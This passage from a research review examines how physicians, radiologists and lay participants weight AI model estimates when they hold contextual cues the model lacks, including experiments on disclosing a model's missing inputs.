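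A third case did involve information that the fellows had and the model lacked. The model flagged as unusual a patient's history of heart valve disease, which could be a reason to limit fluids. But the written description mentioned a recent heart scan that showed no significant valve disease, and the model's inputs did not include scans. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag looked for further evidence, decided that the valve problem had resolved, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. Their response to this contextual cue was justified because the scan result indicated which way to depart from the model's output. But this is a single case with five participants, and no fellow saw the flag without the scan result.

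### Does the largest experiment record the reason?

The largest of these studies is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026), in which 228 American critical care physicians each chose treatments for four to six difficult cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had already rated every possible treatment for each case, and the researchers counted the top-rated ones as optimal.

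These physicians had information that the model did not. The case descriptions included findings from physical examinations and scans, which the researchers had taken from the patients' discharge notes. One patient, for example, looked mildly breathless and had faint crackles in her lungs.

The model's advice on these cases was poor, and always following its single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians took some account of the recommendation. The share choosing exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% without advice to 26.8% with it, and the rise was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

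The physicians were more selective about treatments close to the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with one step more or less vasopressor. The share choosing one of these close treatments fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes was too large to be explained by chance.

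One would expect this kind of selectivity from people who have useful information of their own, but the experiment does not show that the examination findings caused it. Every physician who saw a case also saw its findings, and a specialist can often recognise poor advice from the blood pressure and laboratory results alone. Leaving the crackles out of half the descriptions would have shown whether they made a difference.

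Some physicians in the experiment did complain about missing bedside information. At the end, Sivaraman and colleagues asked open questions about the AI, and 158 physicians wrote comments. Of these, 22 said that contextual details such as bedside assessments would help them decide, and 17 said that the AI would not be useful unless it used more contextual information. Few themes were more common, although 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice. The researchers did not link these general comments to particular decisions, so a physician who wrote that bedside assessment was essential may still have accepted every recommendation.

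### Too many alerts

Clinicians on the wards have a simpler reason to ignore a score, which is the number of alerts they receive. The larger hospital in the Brisbane study had about 150,000 Q-ADDS alerts in 2019, or more than 400 a day, for 116,000 admissions. Blythe and colleagues found that participants often mentioned alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because alerts are frequent and seldom relevant.

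Clinicians override alerts often enough to make it plausible that they set some model outputs aside because a cue is missing. Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. They also report that frontline nurses in their own health system, at Duke University, ignored 86% of alerts from the original NEWS. In discussion groups, the nurses said that they did not understand how the score worked or how to use it in practice, and complained that alerts kept firing for the same patient after staff had not accepted them.

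Clinicians who override 86% of alerts may still be responding to cues the model lacks. Many alerts concern patients who look well, and a nurse who knows that a patient's oxygen is always low may be right to dismiss the alert each time. Her behavior should distinguish this from alert fatigue. A nurse reacting to a cue has to look at the patient or the record before dismissing the alert, whereas a nurse with alert fatigue will dismiss more alerts as the shift goes on, including those for patients she has not seen.

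A change at one Duke hospital cannot show whether alert fatigue was the problem, because several things changed at once. The hospital replaced NEWS with its own score, which staff see only at shift changes. The new score also used more than 40 inputs, displayed risk as a colour, and was mainly for the charge nurses who oversee the ward. If staff responded better to the new score, the reason could have been the less frequent alerts or any of the other changes, including the extra inputs.

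### Preferring one's own judgement

Experts may also discount a model because they discount advice from anyone. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers to make four estimates, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. Three estimates were forecasts, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date, and the fourth was a person's weight, judged from a photograph. Some participants learned that the advice came from an algorithm and others that the same advice came from people.

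The online workers moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals moved little towards the advice, whatever its source, and less than the usual distance in such experiments, which is about 30% of the way. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'. The professionals may have believed they had inside knowledge about international politics, but they were very unlikely to have any about the person in the photograph.

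Another of the experiments compared people's confidence in an algorithm with their confidence in themselves. Participants estimated where an American state ranked by number of airline passengers, and were told that the model had no information that they would not also receive. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose to rely on the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. People can therefore favour their own judgement without a missing cue to justify it, although most participants here still chose the model.

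Neither experiment involved clinicians. To tell whether doctors in a hospital are responding to a missing cue or prefer their own opinion, researchers could compare how much weight doctors give a model's estimate and the same estimate from a colleague who has examined the patient. Doctors who discount the model because it lacks information about how the patient looks should give the colleague's estimate more weight, while those who simply prefer their own opinion should discount both.

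### Seeing the model make a mistake

People also lose confidence in algorithms they have seen fail. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported this in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. As Logg and colleagues describe the experiments, participants who had seen an algorithm make errors became less likely to choose it over a less accurate human forecaster. They tolerated their own and other people's errors more than the algorithm's. Participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose it at least as often as the human.

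Something similar may have happened in the 2023 sepsis study. When the model recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one clinician remarked, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". The algorithm's errors in Dietvorst's experiments were established facts, but this clinician never learned what happened to the patient and judged the advice wrong by the standards of normal practice.

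Clinicians can also learn from a model's mistakes which cues it leaves out. Suppose a nurse sees an ashen patient deteriorate soon after getting a low score, and realises that the score doesn't account for pallor. If she is responding to the missing cue, she should give the score less weight only for ashen patients. If she has instead become averse to the score, she will discount it for everyone.

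### Believing that every patient is different

Some people doubt that any formula can apply to an individual. Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed in 2019 that this doubt helps explain why patients are reluctant to accept medical care from AI. Clinicians sometimes express it too. A nurse with 26 years' experience told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that "everything is very individualized" and that patients' outcomes were completely different. In the 2023 sepsis study, a clinician called it "fraught" to use population-level estimates to care for individual patients.

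This explanation is the hardest to separate from a missing cue, because it amounts to believing that some cue is always missing. But a clinician who believes this may not be able to say what the cue is or which way it should move the estimate. Before showing clinicians the model's estimate, researchers could ask them to name anything unusual about the patient and say whether it raises or lowers the risk. Clinicians who discount the model just as much when they name nothing are not responding to a particular cue.

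### How using a model looks to others

Following a model can make a professional look unskilled. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 freelance workers to sort images with AI recommendations. An evaluator would later decide which workers to invite back for better-paid work. The evaluator would see how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had changed their answer to match the AI.

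Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator would not see it and 26.2% when the evaluator would. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task, again with AI help. Further tests suggested that the workers feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgement. Visibility cannot have changed what they knew about the images, so the experiment is clean evidence that concern about how one looks to others can by itself reduce reliance.

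The size of the effect among clinicians is less clear. Almog cites a study in which physicians rated colleagues who relied on generative AI as less clinically skilled, which suggests that doctors have some reason to worry. But if a hospital requires staff to respond to a score, departing from it may be more awkward than following it. That would be consistent with the reluctance to diverge from Q-ADDS that Blythe and colleagues reported.

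Concern about their image could also affect what clinicians tell researchers. It is more respectable to say they ignored the model because it lacked information about the patient than to admit they didn't want to look as though they needed help. A hospital could test whether image concerns affect use of the model by varying whether colleagues can see who followed it, while keeping the patient and the model's inputs the same. If clinicians discount the model only because a cue is missing, hiding their choices from colleagues should make no difference.

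### When professionals hardly respond at all

The clearest example of experts making little use of a score in real decisions comes from outside medicine. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers read each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomized which model's score the officers saw.

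The two models gave different scores to each of 14,305 applicants. About 4.4% were admitted when the higher score was displayed, compared with 4.0% when the lower score was displayed. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. The data rule out an effect of much more than one percentage point in either direction, but one point would be a quarter of the base admission rate. The officers therefore did not follow the score mechanically, but it may still have influenced them.

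Missing information could explain this result. The models had no access to recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports, and the officers considered letters in their decisions. The way the university presented the score could also explain it, since officers were given the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation. The officers may also have learned little from the score because, apart from the letters and reports, the models used the same application that the officers were about to read. Lee and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish officers who gave the score little weight from those who gave it substantial weight but disregarded modest differences.

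If the officers discounted the score because it did not reflect the letters, the score should have mattered less for applicants with unusually strong or weak letters than for those with bland ones. Lee and colleagues looked at the size of the gap between scores, at high-scoring applicants and at demographic groups, but did not compare applicants by their letters.

### A test that could separate the explanations

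The same comparison would work in a hospital. If clinicians are responding to a missing cue, they will give the model less weight when that cue is informative than when it isn't. Alert fatigue, a preference for one's own judgement, aversion after seeing a model err, a belief that each patient is unique and concern about appearances can also reduce the weight clinicians give to a model, but none of these requires that difference.

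In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinician did best by giving the model a weight of a quarter for the 100 who looked gravely ill and two thirds for the other 900. Her average weight across all patients would be about 63%. A colleague who was tired of alerts might give the model a weight of a quarter for everyone. Both would give the model the same weight for the patients who looked gravely ill, so we could distinguish the two clinicians only by how they used the model for the other 900.

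To measure these weights, researchers would need each clinician's estimates before and after seeing the model's estimate, because they could not calculate the weights from a count of overrides.

Even if clinicians gave the model less weight for patients who look gravely ill, this would not show that the missing cue was the reason. Clinicians may be more confident in their own judgement about such patients, or more afraid of blame if they follow a reassuring score and the patient dies. To test the explanation, researchers would need a second model that does use appearance, and would have to tell clinicians which model they were looking at. If the missing cue is the reason, clinicians should give the second model more weight than the first when a patient looks gravely ill. If they discount both models equally, something else is the reason. None of the clinical studies described here made this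 comparison, and most of the experiments closest to it recruited lay people.

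## What changes when people are told what the model cannot see?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments outside medicine, in which participants, mostly lay people, predicted house prices or product demand. The researchers could choose what the model left out and who was told about it, and they could compare predictions with a known outcome.

### Three missing facts about a house

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 adults in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing site and social media, to each predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Everyone received $6, and the most accurate tenth received another $6.

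Participants saw eight facts about each house, including its year of construction, its zoning and a rating out of ten for its materials and finish. They also saw a price estimate from a model that used only five of them. Holstein and colleagues had withheld the rating, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating from the model. These three facts were hidden predictors, and they were also contextual cues because participants could see them. The model was about 70% accurate and would have been about 81% accurate with all eight facts.

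The researchers chose the houses so that adding the missing facts would have raised the model's estimate for half of them and lowered it for the other half, so participants could not do well just by always estimating higher than the model.

Participants trained on the first 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the other 12 without feedback. One group was told nothing about the missing facts. A second group got a notice at the start of training that listed the missing facts. A third group got the same notice plus a reminder with every house, which highlighted the three facts in yellow and suggested taking them into account. The reminder did not indicate whether a particular fact should raise or lower the price.

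### The model's weight hardly changed

Participants saw the model's estimate before making their own, so Holstein and colleagues could not measure how far each person moved towards it. Instead, they estimated the weights from how predictions varied between houses. A weight of 0.38 on the model means that participants' predictions were on average 0.38 standard deviations higher when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher and the missing facts stayed the same. The weights in the table are sums of the published coefficients for the 12 test houses. The last column shows how much closer participants came to the true price than the model did.

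| Group | Weight on model's estimate | Weight on materials rating | Weight on full bathrooms | Improvement on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.25 | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | $15,560 |
| Notice and reminders | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | $20,226 |

Chance could explain every difference between the group with no notice and the other two. Both groups that knew about the omission put slightly less weight on the model, but the estimates are imprecise. With reminders, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.04. The experiment could have missed a one-third drop in the weight on the model.

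Holstein and colleagues also separated participants by experience. About a quarter, or 172 people, said they had spent "a lot" or "a great deal" of time browsing homes for sale online. Among the other 492, reminders raised the weight people gave the materials rating, the most informative missing fact, from 0.22 to 0.31, a larger rise than chance would easily explain. Any fall in the weight they gave the model was too small to detect.

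During training, reminders increased the weight that less experienced participants gave the model from 0.26 to 0.34, though the increase did not last into the test. This suggests that knowing about an omission does not simply make people trust a model less, and that a reminder can help beginners see what a model is good for while they are still learning to use it.

The weight participants gave the model appeared to fall most among experienced participants who got only the notice at the start. Their average was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for experienced participants with no notice, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. One wrote that the model "did not help my own predictions at all" and gave the gaps in its data as a reason. Some people do treat an omission as a reason to ignore a model altogether, but the experiment does not show how common this is.

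### More consistent predictions from experienced people

Reminders had a clearer effect on how consistently people used the information. Holstein and colleagues measured how much of the variation in participants' predictions they could explain from the model's estimate and the three missing facts. Reminders almost halved the unexplained variation, and all of this change came from experienced participants. Their predictions were much harder to explain than those of less experienced participants without reminders, but about equally hard with them.

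Holstein and colleagues conclude that reminders led experienced people to rely more on a combination of the model and the missing facts. Some participants' written comments fit this conclusion. One started from the model's estimate, assumed it reflected average values for the missing facts, then adjusted the price up or down for each house. This is close to the correct method for a calibrated model, because its estimate is already an average over the possible values of a missing cue.

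The change may also have involved less double counting. The model already accounted for the year of construction, so a participant who raised the price of a new house because it was new would have counted its age twice. The regression left out the five facts that the model used, so such adjustments would have added to the unexplained variation. Participants could infer from a reminder listing three missing facts that the model had the other five, and may have stopped adjusting for those. Experienced participants with reminders did have smaller errors than those with no notice, but this difference could be due to chance.

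One of the missing facts, the type of heating, could have led people to double count in another way. It predicted price well on its own, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than 1%, because the other facts already contained most of the same information. Amin and colleagues analysed this kind of overlap in theory. A notice that a clinical score omits breathlessness could lead clinicians to make the same error.

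The participants did not make this mistake. By the test phase, no group gave heating a weight that differed clearly from zero. During training, less experienced people gave it a weight of 0.15 if they had no notice and about 0.05 if they knew that the model lacked it. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as the notices encouraging beginners to try using heating, but the published coefficients suggest the opposite. The mistake was also easy to avoid, because ten of the 12 training houses had the same type of heating, so feedback gave people little reason to think it mattered.

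### Worse predictions after a single notice

Neither kind of notice about the omission clearly improved participants' accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than the model, by $17,841 per house on average.

Less experienced people who got only the notice at the start made larger errors than those who got no notice. This difference was barely statistically significant and was one of six comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Less experienced people who also got reminders did about as well as those who got no notice.

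Holstein and colleagues suggest that the single notice may have caused algorithm aversion, by lowering trust in the model without showing people how to use it better. The weights participants gave the model provide little support for this explanation. Among less experienced participants, the notice lowered the weight only from 0.37 to 0.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised their price predictions on average, which had no obvious justification, since the missing facts should have lowered the model's estimate for half of the houses.

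Perhaps these participants remembered that the model was missing something but forgot what, and assumed that the missing facts would usually raise a house's value. A doctor could make the same mistake with a patient she has not seen if she raises her estimate of the patient's risk just because the score leaves something out. Reminders may have prevented this mistake by drawing participants' attention back to the rating and bathrooms of the house they were judging.

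Feedback during training probably made the notices less useful. One participant who received no notice worked out that houses with a rating above 6 tended to sell for more than the model predicted. Across all groups, 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing facts when describing how they made their predictions. Clinicians seldom get such quick or clear feedback, and many clinical models have far more than eight inputs, so clinicians might learn more from a notice. But they would also have less chance to correct a bad response to it.

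### The same weight for every product

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested whether people change the weight they give an algorithm when they have private information, meaning information that is not available to the algorithm. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They sometimes also had valuable private information.

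A person who uses private information well departs from the algorithm mainly on the products where she has that information. Under naïve advice weighting, she averages her own prediction and the algorithm's with the same weights for every product. Telling these two behaviors apart requires comparing the weights people use when their private information is valuable with the weights they use when it is not.

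Participants tended towards naïve advice weighting, giving the algorithm's prediction a fixed weight regardless of what they knew themselves. As would be expected, they stayed too close to the prediction when they knew something valuable and moved too far from it when they did not. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Their second experiment tested feature transparency, which means telling users which inputs an algorithm uses without explaining how it uses them. It reduced prediction error by 25%, and participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. The improvement in judgement is the more important result, because a warning that made people trust the algorithm less on every product would have corrected one of their mistakes and made the other worse.

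Feature transparency may remove only part of the problem. If naïve advice weighting had raised someone's error by 61%, a 25% cut would still leave it about 21% higher than it would have been without that weighting. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get people to stop averaging and instead use only their private information to depart from the algorithm's prediction, and error fell by 34%.

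Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas. The manager would have guessed 80, but she knows heavy rain is coming and thinks it will add 30, so she predicts 110. Averaging the two predictions equally gives 105. If she instead adds only the effect of the rain to the algorithm's prediction, she gets 130. On a day when she has no extra information, averaging would lower the prediction to 90 for no good reason, while adjusting would leave it at 100.

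The adjustment can still be too large. If the algorithm's prediction of 100 is an average over wet and dry days, it already includes some of the effect of rain. If it rains one day in three and rain raises sales by 30, sales would be 120 on wet days and 90 on dry ones, so the manager should add 20 on a wet day instead of 30. She should also subtract 10 on a dry day, because the algorithm doesn't know that it is dry.

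Feature transparency helped in this experiment, while the notices about houses did not clearly improve accuracy. One possible reason is that every participant in the housing experiment received 12 rounds of feedback, and even the group with no notice learned from it to use two of the missing facts. Another is that participants had extra information about every house. In the demand task, their information was valuable only in some cases, so they had more to gain from knowing when not to adjust the algorithm's prediction.

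### Seeing the whole formula

More information about a model is not always better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay participants predicted New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same estimates from the model. Some participants knew that the model used all eight facts, and others knew that it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some could see the model's formula, and others could not.

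Most of the apartments were ordinary, but two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for these were far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula were, on the whole, less likely to correct these errors, even though anyone who read the two-input model's formula could have noticed that it left out the number of bedrooms.

This probably happened because the formula gave people too much to take in. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants for their own estimates before showing them the model, those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, some participants also saw a message pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the harm from showing the formula almost disappeared. The formula with all eight inputs produced the worst results on several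 measures, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

These findings are compatible with those on feature transparency. A list of inputs is much shorter than a formula, and people can use it to check whether the model has a given piece of information. A formula also shows how the model weighs each input, but people do not need the weights to notice that bedrooms are missing from the inputs.

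The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. This shift did not differ meaningfully between a two-input model with a visible formula and an eight-input black box, even though people knew that the first left out six of the eight facts on the screen and believed that the second used them all. This is some evidence that an omission does not by itself reduce reliance. However, only one group saw the formula, and that could have hidden an effect of the missing inputs.

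The participants were no worse off for failing to discount the simpler model. It was almost exactly as accurate as the one with eight inputs, and the two gave the same rounded estimate for every apartment in the experiment. The number of missing inputs, six in this case, does not show how much information a model lacks.

### Knowing about the gap without having the cue

A person may know that a model lacks some information but be unable to supply it, like a doctor who hears a score over the telephone. *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest experiment to this situation. Participants priced 15 houses with help from an AI that had the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but no photograph. The researchers stressed to participants in the introduction that the AI had not seen the photographs.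 Only about half of the 101 people in the analysis could see the photographs themselves.

Each participant made an unaided prediction, saw the AI's estimate with an uncertainty range, and then gave a final answer. The table shows the average error.

| | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's first prediction | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Final prediction, after seeing the AI's | $160,095 | $148,009 |

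The AI's own error was $163,080. In their final predictions, people with the photograph were clearly more accurate than the AI, and people without it were about as accurate as the AI. The photograph still helped after people had seen the AI's estimate, but it reduced their error by only $12,000, compared with about $51,000 in first predictions. The AI may already have captured much of what the photograph shows, such as whether a house is in an expensive area. Participants may also have given too little weight to what they saw in the photograph.

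The people without photographs are more informative about disclosure because they knew what the AI lacked but could not supply it. Their first predictions were much worse than the AI's, so if they had gone back to them because the AI lacked a photograph, their final errors should have been far larger than the AI's, but they were not. They may still have discounted the AI a little, since averaging two estimates can cancel some of the errors in each. To measure any such discounting, Hemmer and colleagues would have needed another group that did not know about the missing photographs.

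Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, offer a theory of why the photograph helps. They distinguish information asymmetry, where a person and an AI have different information, from capability asymmetry, where they process the same information differently. One of their examples is a radiologist who can talk to the patient or read the medical record, while the AI has only the X-ray image.

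Hemmer and colleagues also distinguish two ways a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. Suppose the AI is wrong by $100,000 on one house and $20,000 on another, and the person is wrong by $40,000 and $90,000. Choosing the better estimate for each house would give an average error of $30,000, compared with $60,000 for the AI alone. They call this possible gain the inherent part of complementarity. The collaborative part comes from final answers that are more accurate than both original estimates, which can happen when one estimate is too high, the other is too low, and the person chooses a value in between.

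In their own housing study, access to a photograph increased the inherent part, both the possible gain and the gain people achieved. This supports the idea that a missing cue matters most by affecting when people choose to depart from the model. It also shows that a notice has limits, because telling someone that the AI has no photograph does not improve her own price estimate if she has no photograph either.

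### No such experiment with clinicians

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how clinicians' reliance on a model changes when they are told which inputs it lacks. The closest clinical experiments varied other things. One, for example, varied whether radiologists had the patient's history.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* studied whether physicians learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not explain in detail how the AI classified patients or say whether anyone had validated it. They thought participants probably assumed it was validated and error-free. If so, doctors who hear nothing about a model's limits may start with too much confidence in it, and telling them about those limits could justifiably reduce their reliance on it. But the participants had no patient histories or other information of their own to compare with the AI's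 suggestions, so the experiment could not show whether they would have used a contextual cue.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists who checked medications. Half used a black-box AI, and half used an AI that showed its uncertainty. Showing the uncertainty generally made decisions faster and protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a medication. Bad advice from the black-box AI made pharmacists less accurate.

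An uncertainty display and a list of missing inputs give clinicians different information. A model that has no data on skin colour will show the same uncertainty for two patients with the same recorded values, even if only one is ashen. A nurse may learn from the display that patients with these values vary a great deal, but not that this patient's colour is a reason to raise the estimate. A list of missing inputs could prompt her to consider colour, although she would still have to judge how much it matters.

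The results on house prices and product demand may not apply to a hospital, for several reasons. Holstein and colleagues gave participants an exact value for each missing fact, while a clinician has to notice pallor and judge how severe it is. She may also already know what a familiar score leaves out. Participants with more experience of house prices responded differently from the others, even though their experience came only from browsing. Experience of treating patients could change the effect of a notice even more.

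### Everywhere, or only where the person knows more?

The experiments do not show that disclosure always lowers reliance. In the housing experiment, any fall in the average weight people gave the model was too small to detect, and during training, less experienced people who received reminders gave it more weight. Each group's result is a single average across all the houses, so it does not show whether people departed further from the model for a house with an exceptional finish than for an ordinary one.

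The demand experiments come closer to an answer. Feature transparency helped people choose better when and how to depart from the algorithm, as one would expect if disclosure lowers reliance mainly where a person has a useful cue. Disclosure may raise reliance in other cases, because someone who learns that the algorithm already has her information loses a reason to override it. But people don't always respond this selectively. In the housing experiment, less experienced people who got the single notice predicted higher prices for houses generally.

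For lay people, the evidence favours a selective effect of disclosure when they know which inputs the model lacks and have the missing information themselves. It is reasonable to predict the same effect in clinicians, but nobody has tested this. A direct test would give only some clinicians a list of the model's inputs and separately vary whether they could see the patient. If disclosure works selectively, the list should make clinicians who can see that the patient is ashen rely less on the model, and make little difference to those who have only the chart.

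## How do radiologists combine a patient's history with an AI that has not read it?

Researchers have already done half of that test in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray, and every radiologist knew this. The experiment shows what clinicians do with a contextual cue they have, but it had no comparison group that was unaware of the omission. The results below come from the paper's November 2025 version.

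A patient's history can resolve an ambiguous X-ray. A cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation. Without one, cancer becomes more likely. In the experiment, the history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were much more useful than others. One consisted only of the word "Trauma". In another, the doctor described a 74-year-old woman whose fall nobody saw, and said he or she wanted to rule out broken ribs, pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

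The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019. Its developers at Stanford trained it on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients to estimate the probability of 14 common findings. Radiologists may respond differently to a newer model.

### Four conditions

Each radiologist worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the history added, and with both. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of each finding and chose whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudiness in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

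The cases came from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, who worked for a hospital group in Vietnam, each read 60 cases in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The other 35 each read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. In the two smaller groups, Agarwal and colleagues could compare a radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

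Before starting, participants read that the AI used only the X-ray, saw figures on its accuracy, and looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions. They then took a short quiz. One question was whether the AI's prediction used the clinical history as well as the X-ray, and participants had to answer it correctly before they could begin.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those of five chest specialists who had seen both the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. A radiologist who gave a 30% probability to a finding that was present therefore had an error of 70 percentage points.

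### Better with the history, no better with the AI

The table shows the average error and the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's. Both are in percentage points and are sums of the published coefficients.

| Information | Error | Distance from the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 22.6 | 21.2 |
| X-ray and history | 21.7 | 21.1 |
| X-ray and AI | 22.9 | 17.2 |
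| X-ray, history and AI | 22.1 | 17.3 |

Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' error by 4.0%, or 0.9 percentage points. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18.3% closer to those predictions but did not make them more accurate on average. They could have gained from the predictions, because the AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of them. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

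Radiologists' assessments moved 4.0 points closer to the AI's predictions when they saw those predictions with only the X-ray, and 3.8 points closer when they also had the patient's history. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about a fifth. On average, then, radiologists gave the predictions nearly as much weight when they had information they knew the AI lacked. They may still have given the AI less weight for some patients and more for others.

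The benefit of the history is less certain than the 4.0% suggests. The specialists had read the history too, so a suggestive note could have pushed them and the participants towards the same answer, even if it was wrong. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the majority view of participants who had read the history as the standard, having the history reduced error by 1.4 points. It made no clear difference when the standard was the view of participants who had seen only the X-ray, or when they kept only the findings on which the specialists' verdict was clear. The history evidently brings radiologists' judgments closer to those of colleagues who have read it. It probably makes them more accurate as well, but these data cannot prove it.

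### The updating equation

The AI's average effect of roughly zero was a mixture of help and harm. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was nearly certain that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists combined the AI's information with their own. Leaving out a constant, their equation is:

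log(final odds) = b × log(AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds come from her estimate without the AI, which reflects everything she knows about the patient, including the history if she has read it. The AI's evidence is the likelihood ratio of its prediction. Her final odds come from her estimate after she sees that prediction.

The weights b and d measure how fully the radiologist uses the AI's information and her own, respectively. Both equal 1 if she updates correctly, provided that the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to her own reading. If b is smaller than d, she gives the AI's information too little weight relative to her own, which is called automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she gives it too much, which is called automation bias.

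From 11,420 pairs of estimates, Agarwal and colleagues found that b was 0.26 and d was 0.87. Suppose a radiologist gives a patient even odds (1 to 1) of having pneumonia. The AI's prediction is four times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without, and it tells her something new. She should raise her estimate to 80% (odds of 4 to 1). With a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence, her odds rise only to about 1.4 to 1 (4 to the power 0.26), or 59%. In this example, d makes no difference because the logarithm of even odds is zero.

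Open distrust does not seem to explain the low weight participants gave the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice.

The finding of automation neglect depends on using the radiologists' estimates as they reported them. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated the estimates to match how often the findings were present, b rose to 0.59 and d fell to 0.62. By these figures, radiologists underused the AI's evidence and their own almost equally. In the pneumonia example, the estimate would rise to 69%.

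The published weights also pool readings made with and without the history, so they do not show whether b is lower when a radiologist has read the history, which would be the most useful thing to know about reliance.

### When a decisive cue meets a contrary verdict

This kind of equation may describe some situations badly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 American residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their estimates. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI reaches its verdicts.) Participants changed their estimates most when they were almost certain and the AI disagreed, whereas the updating equation predicts that people who are almost certain will hardly change their estimates. Two other updating rules predicted participants' answers better.

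The same pattern appeared whether or not participants had information about the AI's training and accuracy. This pattern could matter for contextual cues because a cue is most valuable when it makes a clinician almost certain. A radiologist whose patient has a revealing history might defer more to an AI that disagrees than a weight of 0.26 implies.

However, these were lay people, and the AI gave them only a verdict, while CheXpert gave radiologists a probability. Kovach and colleagues also note that in an early version of the radiology paper, the equation fitted better than 11 alternatives. The equation summarizes the radiologists' average behavior reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one of them will do with an unusual patient.

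### How double counting turns help into harm

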